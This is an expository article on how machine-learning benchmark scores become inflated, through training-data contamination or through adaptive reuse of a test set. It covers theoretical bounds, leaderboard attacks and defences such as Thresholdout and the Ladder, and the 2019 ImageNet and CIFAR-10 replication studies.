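# Test-set leakage and test-set reuse: two different ways a machine-learning benchmark score becomes inflated

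## Two ways a test score can overstate ability

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared test for models. It consists of a fixed set of items, such as exam questions or labelled photographs, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers use the scores to compare designs and report progress, and outsiders treat them as evidence of what a model can do.

A test score can overstate a model's ability for two reasons. The model's training data may have included the test items, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Or developers may have tried many models on the same items and kept the one that scored best, which is a risk of reusing a test. These problems work by different mechanisms, although people often discuss them as one, and evidence that one does little harm need not apply to the other.

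### Training data, test sets and leaderboards

A modern model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, called the training data, and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. An image classifier trains on labeled pictures, while a language model trains mostly on text, much of it scraped from the web, and its desired output is the next word or fragment of a word.

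Success on the training data is weak evidence of ability. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that an image network typically has more parameters than training examples and ends up fitting essentially all of the examples. Researchers therefore hold back some items as a test set, which many papers call the holdout set. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarizes the practice in three rules: split the data in two, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the test part. A leaderboard is a public table of this ranking. One prominent language-model benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the same essay reports that technology executives now quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

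Hardly anyone cares about those 14,042 questions for their own sake. What people want to know is how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Suppose that the items come from some wide source $D$, and that the test set $S$ is a sample of $n$ items from it. The model $f$ then has two accuracies:

$$A_S(f) = \frac{\text{items in } S \text{ that } f \text{ answers correctly}}{n}, \qquad A_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x) = y].$$

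The test score is $A_S$. Population accuracy, $A_D$, is the accuracy the model would have on unlimited new items from the same source. Inflation is $A_S - A_D$ when the test score is higher. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) defines the same two quantities in terms of errors and observes that nearly all empirical work in the field treats the test figure as a stand-in for the population figure. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the listed questions from "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar ones.

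Some gap between a test score and ability is unavoidable, because any sample of items is a little easier or harder than the population it came from. If the model was chosen without using the test items, this error is small and can be calculated. Recht and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of at most about one percentage point for 10,000 items, and the same calculation gives about three points for 1,000. The error is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

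All of this depends on the model being independent of the test items. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain that this independence makes a holdout score a valid estimate and lets an analyst put a confidence interval around it. Contamination and repeated selection each break that independence.

### Contamination

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model's population accuracy is 70%. A teacher copies 300 of the questions, with their answers, onto a quiz page. A web crawler collects the page, and it ends up in the developer's training data. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at reproducing the page, including the answers. If the model retains all 300 answers and gets 70% of the other 700 questions right, it scores 79%. Its population accuracy is still 70%, so the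 score is inflated by nine percentage points. Nobody cheated, and the developer may not know about the leak.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) defines it in much the same way, as benchmark data inside the corpora used for pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training. A quiz page is only one way in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several others:

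- crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files from a public repository;
- blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups preserve the structure of the problems;
- developers fine-tune a model on question-and-answer collections that include benchmark-like material;
- practitioners add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

The copies need not be verbatim. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for very large text collections. The tool matched an MMLU question about the two most common causes of food-borne illness in the United States and Europe to a passage stating that certain bacteria and viruses "are the most common causes of foodborne illness in the United States and Europe". Only the tool's looser search flagged this match, which was classed as "semantic contamination" in a manual check. It is a borderline case because the passage covers the subject of the question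 without repeating the question or its options. It is hard to say how much such a passage would help a model answer the question.

Contamination inflates a score when a model answers test items correctly because it memorized them in training. A correct answer alone does not show whether this happened. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without ever having seen the sum. The paper separates what a model retains about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. Only the second helps on new items, so in the quiz-page example, the 300 stored answers do not help with question 1,001.

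### Score-guided selection

Now suppose that the same 1,000 questions exist only on the organiser's server. A team trains 200 versions of its model, varying settings such as the learning rate, the mix of training text or the wording of the prompt. It submits every version and publishes the highest score.

Suppose also that the settings make no real difference, so every version has a population accuracy of 70%. The scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The highest of 200 independent draws lies on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the team can expect to publish a score near 74%, which is inflated by about four points. This calculation somewhat overstates the inflation, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so chance separates their scores less than it would separate independent draws. Some settings are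 also better than others, so picking the top score captures some real improvement as well as luck, which is why developers tune this way.

Dwork and colleagues say that testing many predictors and reporting only the best is a well-known source of overfitting to the holdout set. Correcting for this is easy when the team fixed its list of candidates in advance, but harder when each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, which is how people usually work. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how teams in a machine-learning competition refine their current approach when their score improves and try a different one when it drops. Once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data, even though the team has never seen any of it.

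The same thing happens across a research field. Arora and Zhang point out that teams search automatically through huge numbers of models, publish the best, and borrow design ideas and code from one another's publications. Each published model therefore contains a little information about the test set, which is passed on to later models. Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that results from repeatedly choosing or tuning models by their scores on one test set.

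None of the 200 versions was trained on test items, so each has the same weights it would have had if the benchmark did not exist. The test scores only determine which version is selected.

### How much passes from the test to the model

Information theory allows a rough comparison of the two mechanisms. A score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct, so it carries at most $\log_2 1001$, or about 10 bits. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions carry $1000 \times \log_2 4 = 2000$ bits, if each option is equally likely to be correct. A typical score carries less than 10 bits. If people already expect a model to get about 70%, nearly all the plausible results lie between 655 and 745 correct, and the exact score adds only about 6 bits.

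The 200 scores that the team in the example saw, at 10 bits each, could again carry up to 2,000 bits, but only the information that reaches the published model matters. If the team wrote down its settings beforehand and kept the best, the test affected the model only through a choice of one in 200, which is $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. More information can reach the model if the team revises its approach after every score, but a team that asks only whether the new version beat the old one takes a single bit from each trial.

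A leaked answer key also provides a different kind of information from a score, because it shows the correct answer to each question. The developer cannot tell from a score of 700 out of 1,000 which questions the model missed, since roughly $2^{876}$ different patterns of right and wrong answers would produce that score.

The number of bits limits the possible damage. Dwork and colleagues argue that if everything an analyst has learned from a dataset fits into $k$ bits, the analyst can have received at most $2^k$ different messages. For each message, the next analysis has some small probability of going wrong on a fresh sample. Adding these probabilities over all $2^k$ messages gives an upper limit on the total risk, and this limit is lower when $k$ is small. Arora and Zhang state a related result for models. If $k$ bits suffice to describe a model, then with high probability its test error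 and population error differ by at most $c\sqrt{k/N}$, where $N$ is the number of test items and $c$ is a small constant. With 1,000 items and 7.6 bits, the square root is about 0.09. With 2,000 bits it is 1.41, and the bound guarantees nothing because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. This kind of argument then can't rule out inflation, but that doesn't prove that a contaminated model's score is inflated.

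Arora and Zhang also tried the idea on real models. They imagined a referee who knows everything known up to the day the test set was created and nothing discovered since, and they estimated the length of the shortest instructions from which this referee could rebuild a model. For two well-known image classifiers developed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates ranged from 362 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and which earlier work they took as given. One of the two, ResNet-152, had a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 test images (counting an error when the right label is missing from the model's five best guesses). The bound on its population error was between 7.39% and 9.49%, which is loose but informative for a benchmark that tens of thousands of papers had already used. However, the argument requires the referee to be independent of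 the test set, and the referee takes the training data as given. If the training data contain the test items, the referee is no longer independent, and a short description of the model does not protect against an inflated score.

Language models have enough capacity to store an answer key. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 2,000-bit answer key would fill the capacity of fewer than 600 parameters, and these models have billions. However, the estimate comes from small models trained on random strings, and a real model must also recognise each question to use a stored answer. A quiz page also competes for space with the rest of the training text, which for one model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters, is 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The capacity estimate therefore leaves open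 whether a model will retain a page that appeared only once in its training text.

### One vocabulary for two causes

Writers use "overfitting to the benchmark", and sometimes "contamination", for both mechanisms. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, warn that techniques selected over the years for their success on a popular benchmark can lead to overfitting, "effectively contaminating the benchmark". This can happen even if no test item has leaked. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* mentions "data leakage and potential overfitting" together when it summarises analyses of mathematics benchmarks. Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test set as the extreme case of adapting a model to it. Their treatment is mathematically defensible, because both mechanisms break the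 same independence assumption, but it hides the difference in how much information the model receives.

Other documents treat the two problems separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, raises contamination in its discussion of choosing a benchmark. Much later, it warns that the process of bringing out a model's best performance can itself overfit. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that contamination alone covers at least five failures, and that a private test set addresses one of them. Its categories still need work, because two outside coders who applied them agreed only weakly, with a median kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

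A remedy for one cause of inflation can leave the other in place. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation tests models on unpublished data in a closed environment, which keeps the items out of training corpora. But it also gives developers scores, and a developer who returns often enough can use them to choose the version that scores best. A team could disclose all 200 of its settings and correct its published score for the number of attempts, but a quiz page scraped into the training data would still inflate that score. Some practices combine the two causes or fall between them, such as training on material that resembles the benchmark's task without containing its items.

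The older benchmarks have held up surprisingly well under heavy reuse. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay credits ImageNet with supporting real improvements for nearly a decade, and cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. By the textbook, the essay remarks, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both in 2019, accuracy fell, but they attributed the fall mainly to harder images and not to years of tuning. These findings come from classifiers trained on fixed, known collections of images, though people often cite them as grounds for trusting reused benchmarks in general. Language models learn from web crawls, and the essay concedes that the people who evaluate such a model can neither find out nor control what was in its training data. It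 is therefore unclear whether the good record of reused benchmarks extends to models trained on web text.

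## What theory predicted about reusing a test set, up to 2015

Researchers were surprised that ImageNet and CIFAR-10 stayed useful for so long, because the theory of test-set reuse allowed for much larger errors. By 2015 the theory had two main results about how far a test score can differ from population accuracy. The error grows very slowly with the number of models if developers fix them all before seeing any scores, but when developers choose models in response to earlier scores, it can grow fast enough that a few thousand submissions make a leaderboard with 10,000 test items useless.

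### Models fixed in advance

Consider first a single model whose developer has never seen the test set. Its score is an average of $n$ independent results, each right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far such an average can fall from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big[\,|A_S(f) - A_D(f)| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 items, the chance of an error above 1.4 percentage points is at most 5%. The usual margin of about one point is tighter, but Hoeffding's inequality extends easily to many models. If developers score $k$ models that they fixed beforehand, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the resulting limit as $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of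 failure, $\delta$, and solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin of error grows as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 10,000 items and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million.

Exact calculations allow even more reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) considered ImageNet's 50,000 test images and models with a population accuracy of 75.6%. Developers could score 257,397 such models, fixed in advance, with a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for only about 550 models. However, Blum and Hardt proved that, with $k$ models and $n$ test examples, no method of estimating the leader's accuracy can bring the worst-case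 error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even when the models are fixed in advance.

### How lucky the best score is

These limits apply to the largest error among all $k$ scores. People who read a leaderboard care mostly about the top score, whose expected inflation follows from the same calculation as in the earlier example of 200 equally good versions. Suppose that 100 models each have a population accuracy of 80%, that their mistakes are independent, and that the test has 1,000 items. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance deviation, is

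$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or about 1.3 points. The highest of 100 such scores lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, at about 83.2%. For 1,000 models the multiplier rises to 3.24.

| Models | Test items | Standard error (points) | Expected best score | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 83.2% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 84.1% | 4.1 |
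| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 81.3% | 1.3 |

Testing ten times as many models adds only 0.9 points to the inflation, while using ten times as many test items divides it by about 3.2, so the size of the test set matters more here than the number of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to any kind of candidate. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the same "winner's curse" among candidate prompts for a language model.

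### Models chosen in response to scores

Adding up the chances of failure for $k$ models works only if all $k$ models were fixed before anyone saw a score. If the developer adapts to the scores, the sum has to include every model the developer might have built in response to any possible scores.

That number is enormous. A test of $n$ items can return $n+1$ different scores, so a developer with a fixed rule for responding to them might build any of $n+1$ second models and any of $(n+1)^2$ third models. By round $k$, as Mania and colleagues count them, there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possibilities. Putting this number in place of $k$ in the earlier formula gives

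$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Now $k$ is outside the logarithm, so the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from the slowly changing factor $\ln(n+1)$. For ten models and 10,000 items, the margin is 1.7 points if the developer fixed the list in advance and 6.6 points if the developer chose each model in response to the earlier scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, express the same change as the number of items needed to keep the error at a given size. That number grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the analyst fixes them in advance, but in direct proportion to the number of questions if the analyst adapts them to exact answers to earlier ones. The paper compares this adaptation to what the statisticians Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths", in which an analyst runs one analysis but would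 have run others if the data had looked different.

An upper limit doesn't show that errors ever get that large. Dwork and colleagues cite an older reason for concern, a 1983 simulation by David Freedman. Freedman fitted an equation to variables that had no relation to the outcome, dropped those that looked unimportant, and refitted it on the same data. The second fit showed apparently significant relationships where none existed. For test scores, Blum and Hardt found a strategy that reaches an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ without any knowledge of the subject.

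### A score of 60% from random guesses

Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers came from coin flips. No model can have a population accuracy other than 50% on such questions. The analyst can submit lists of answers and see their scores, but nothing else. A slightly strengthened version of Blum and Hardt's attack then goes as follows:

1. The analyst submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, with a standard error of half a point.
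2. The analyst reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list with 49.6% correct becomes a list with 50.4% correct, and the 1,000 lists now average about 50.4%.
3. For each question, the analyst takes the answer that most of the lists give, and submits these majority answers as a new list.

On an average question, about 504 lists now give the right answer and 496 the wrong one. Chance shifts this eight-vote margin by about 32 votes in either direction, so the majority is right on only about 60% of the questions, which gives it a leaderboard score of about 60%. On new questions, the majority vote is still no better than guessing. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 voters and a score near 57%.

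If the analyst had published the best of the 1,000 random lists, the expected score would have been 51.6%. The other eight points or so come from combining the lists. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to inflate the score this much. The analyst takes one bit from each score, whether it is above or below 50%, and uses all 1,000 bits to build the final submission. With 4,000 lists, the reported score would rise to about 69%.

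Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, tried to limit this kind of overfitting by restricting how often teams could submit and rounding scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt showed that the attack works as long as the reported scores are within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the exact ones, where $n$ is the number of test items. For 10,000 items that is one percentage point, so rounding to five places doesn't help. Kaggle also held back part of the test set for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard can still mislead everyone who uses it during the competition.

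Inflating a score by reusing a test set is harder when each question has more possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) later proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, for an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the correct answers, the number of scores needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers.

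### The reusable holdout

One response to these results is to discourage adaptive work, for example by requiring researchers to register their full plan in advance. Hardt considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis. He and his co-authors looked for a way to let analysts adapt freely while limiting what they learn about the test set.

They found their tools in differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics about a dataset without exposing any individual in it. In its strictest form, the definition says that a randomised algorithm $M$ is private if, for every set of outputs $O$ and any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single item,

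$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O]$$

for some small $\alpha$. Changing one item hardly changes what anyone sees. Dwork and colleagues proved that if an analyst learns about a dataset only through such an algorithm, the models the analyst builds will, with high probability, score about the same on that dataset as on the population.

The simplest private method is to add random noise to every score. In the attack above, noise with a standard deviation of one point would cut the inflation from about ten points to about 4.5, because the analyst would often reverse the wrong lists. With suitable noise, the number of items needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of adaptive questions. This is a large gain, but other theorists showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use $n$ items to accurately answer many more than $n^2$ arbitrary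 adaptive questions.

The reusable holdout avoids this ceiling because it gives the analyst much less information most of the time. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm compares accuracy on the two sets:

- If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the analyst receives the training accuracy. The only news is that the holdout set roughly agrees.
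- If they differ by more, the analyst receives the holdout accuracy with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer then lies within a chosen tolerance of the population accuracy until the budget runs out. With n holdout items, an analyst can check a number of models exponential in n this way, as long as the number of models that overfit the training set stays below roughly n².

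Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate when the analyst checked it on the same holdout set in the ordinary way. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the inflation essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

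The formal guarantee is impractical as stated. The theorem requires about seven million holdout items to check 1,000 models to within five points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings to be used directly, and their experiment worked with looser ones.

Modern image networks fit nearly all of their training examples, so their training accuracy is almost always well above their holdout accuracy, and nearly every check would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that any other preliminary estimate can replace the training accuracy. For example, an organiser could use the score on a second set of held-back items, but would then have to collect that set too.

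### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show how good each team's best submission is, which is an easier problem than the one Thresholdout solves. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for this. It stores each team's best score so far and scores each new submission privately. If the new score beats the old best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the team sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the team sees its old best again and can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

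A team's displayed score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times. To record everything the team has learned from $k$ submissions, it is enough to note when each improvement came and what the new score was, which takes at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. For 1,000 submissions and a step of five points this is about 360 bits, whereas 1,000 exact scores on a 10,000-item test could carry more than 13,000. Fewer bits mean fewer models that the team might have ended up building, and the argument for fixed models then works again. With a well-chosen step, the displayed score stays within an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the population accuracy of the team's best submission. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm, and teams can adapt in any way they like.

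The Ladder's guarantee becomes useful only after many submissions. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the theorem can limit the error to about 18 points at 95% confidence, which is more than the ten points the majority-vote attack gains from ordinary scores. With 10,000 submissions, the attack would gain about 29 points, while the Ladder's limit would rise only to about 20.

The Ladder does much better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. A sequence of 1,000 random scores sets a new record only seven or eight times on average, so an attacker who sees only the records has very few lists to combine. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to exploit the Ladder's output and simulated it on a leaderboard with 4,000 items. They used a version of the Ladder that replaces the fixed step with a rough significance test. Ordinary scoring produced strong inflation, while the Ladder's error was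 no larger than expected from the luckiest random list.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's ordinary scores, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. The original contest had shown little overfitting. The top 50 submissions tended to do slightly worse on the public part of the test set than on the private part, the opposite of what adaptive overfitting would produce. One contest is weak evidence, but it suggested that competitors may not behave much like the attacker in the theory. Blum and Hardt suggested this could be because analysts who act only on clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

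The guarantee for each team also assumes that no participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so the organiser would need about ten times as many items if someone had ten accounts.

### Scores as the only view of the test set

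All of these results assume that the analyst learns about the test answers only through scores. In the formal model that Feldman and colleagues use, the analyst proposes a classifier, receives its accuracy on the test set, and repeats this $k$ times. Their upper limits still hold if the analyst can read the test questions, as Kaggle competitors can, as long as the correct answers stay hidden.

If the answers are in the training data, the number of scores no longer measures how much the model has learned from the test set. Suppose a model has memorized the answer key to the coin-flip test and its developer submits it once. With $k = 1$ and 10,000 items, the formula for fixed models gives a margin of 1.4 points, but the model scores 100%, which is 50 points above its population accuracy. The formula doesn't apply here because it requires a model that is independent of the test items.

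The remedies do not help either when a model has memorized the test set. Noise of about a point would hardly change a score of 100%, and the Ladder would report the score as a large improvement. The reusable holdout could even make the model appear to generalize, because it checks for a gap between training accuracy and holdout accuracy, and a model that has memorized both sets has no gap.

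## The ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle replications of 2019

An analyst who deliberately attacks a test set can inflate a score by ten points or more, but the theory does not show how much inflation ordinary research produces. Measuring that inflation requires two scores for the same model, one on the reused test set and one on items that had no influence on the model. Two 2019 studies obtained such pairs. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures years later. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the public and private parts of the test sets in 120 Kaggle competitions. Neither study found much adaptive overfitting, although accuracy fell sharply on the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

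### Rebuilding two test sets

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under about 75,000 keywords. Paid students picked out pictures that clearly showed one of ten classes, such as airplanes, cats or trucks. The published dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Many suitable pictures remained in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could draw new ones from it. They traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and reproduced the mix of keywords within each class. The mix matters because some classes have unusual contents; the most common keyword among the airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber".

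One researcher then acted as the student labellers and chose about 9,000 candidate images under the original instructions. A second acted as the CIFAR-10 team and rejected unclear images. From the rest they assembled a set of 2,000, leaving out near-copies of each other and of CIFAR-10 images.

ImageNet was harder to replicate. Its creators never released the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on a labelled "validation set" of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers also tuned their models on that set, making it the reused test set in practice, so Recht and colleagues replicated it. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied nearly all the original validation images, for photographs from just after the original collection. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet.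 The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked the images in grids of 48 that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class. The grids also contained some original validation images, so the researchers had selection frequencies for old and new images from the same workers. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the originals. They then checked all 10,000 by hand and replaced images until none were wrong or duplicates.

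The researchers completed each new test set before scoring any classifier on it. They kept both sets smaller than the originals, partly because a longer search might have used up the clear pictures and left only difficult ones.

### Three sources of a drop

Suppose a model scores $A_S$ on the original test set $S$ and $A_{S'}$ on the fresh test set $S'$. The original items came from a source $D$ and the new ones from a source $D'$, which the researchers tried to make identical to $D$. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into three parts. They write the formula with error rates; with accuracies it becomes

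$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

The adaptivity gap is the inflation of the original score, and it grows when developers fit their choices to the particular items in $S$. The distribution gap is the change in population accuracy when the new source is systematically easier or harder than the old one. The last term is sampling error, because no model in the study depended on the new images. It is at most one point for the 10,000 ImageNet images, as given earlier, and at most about 1.2 points for the 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

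If a single model's accuracy falls from 93% on the original test set to 85% on the new one, the whole drop could be inflation from years of tuning, or the new images could just be harder. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many models from different years. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones if adaptive overfitting were the main cause. The researchers expected CIFAR-10 to show this most clearly, because its small images let many more people train and tune models on it.

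### Lower scores in nearly the same order

The study tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet, and every model lost accuracy. The models ranged from methods that predate modern neural networks, through AlexNet, an early and influential image network, to the best models of 2018. The researchers used already trained models where they could and otherwise ran code published by the models' creators.

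| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | Fresh test set | Drop (points) | Rank, original → fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
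| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With five guesses allowed per image, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues estimated that this loss was equal to about five years of progress in the field.

The order of the models hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places, and many of the models that swapped places had almost equal scores to begin with. A straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one quite well:

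$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad A_{S'} \approx 1.69\,A_S - 72.7\%, \qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad A_{S'} \approx 1.11\,A_S - 20.2\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. For two CIFAR-10 models that score 90% and 95% on the original test set, the fitted line predicts about 79.4% and 87.9% on the new one, so the better model's lead grows from 5 points to about 8.5.

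### Why the slope matters

Consider first a fresh test set that is exactly as hard as the original. When one model improves on another, its gain on the original test set is the sum of a real gain in population accuracy and any increase in inflation. Only the real gain carries over to the new items, so

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{gain in population accuracy}}{\text{gain in population accuracy} + \text{increase in inflation}}.$$

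If one model scores 90% on the original test set and a later one scores 95%, but three of those five points came from adapting to the test set, the later model would lead by only two points on new items. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy would then be 0.4. Growing adaptive overfitting should therefore produce a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and concluded that adaptivity was an unlikely explanation for the drops in accuracy on the new test sets.

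This reasoning needs a qualification. The fresh test sets evidently differed in difficulty from the originals, and a harder test can steepen the slope by itself. Two models that score 97% and 98% on an easy test are close together partly because neither has much room to improve, and harder items spread them out.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this effect in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. The probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy $A$ falls by the same amount on the scale $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

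The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this model well. The fall on the transformed scale is 0.45 for the best classifier, 0.47 for ResNet-110 and 0.50 for the weakest. Across all 34 classifiers it ranges from 0.40 to 0.57, with no clear trend from weak to strong. A uniform fall of 0.47 would give an average slope of about 1.7 over this range of scores, close to the slope in the data. Harder images can therefore explain the steep slope even if later models are no more robust. If inflation grew with accuracy, the fall would be larger for the best models, and the CIFAR-10 scores show little sign of that.

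On ImageNet, the drop measured in probit units grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. If it had stayed at 0.31, PNASNet would have scored about 73.7% on the new test set instead of 72.2%. That extra loss of 1.5 points is small compared with PNASNet's total drop of 10.7 points, and the probit model would also predict it if the new images varied more in difficulty than the old ones. Still, a slope of 1.11 on ordinary accuracies doesn't rule out a slight growth in inflation.

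### How the choice of images changed the scores

If adaptive overfitting did not cause most of the drop, the new images must have been harder. Recht and colleagues tested whether small changes in how they chose images could matter that much. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. For one, they sampled ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. For the other, they took the ten images per class that the largest share of workers had selected.

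| Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points between the three sets, although all the images had correct labels and came from the same source. The adaptivity gap can't explain this variation, because it depends only on the models and the original test set, which stayed the same. Apart from sampling error, the differences come from the choice of images. The experiment shows that a distribution gap could be large enough to produce the whole 11.8-point drop, but it doesn't measure how much of the drop that gap caused.

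The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers, slightly lower than the matched set's 0.73. By this measure the matched images should have been no harder than the originals, yet models did much worse on them.

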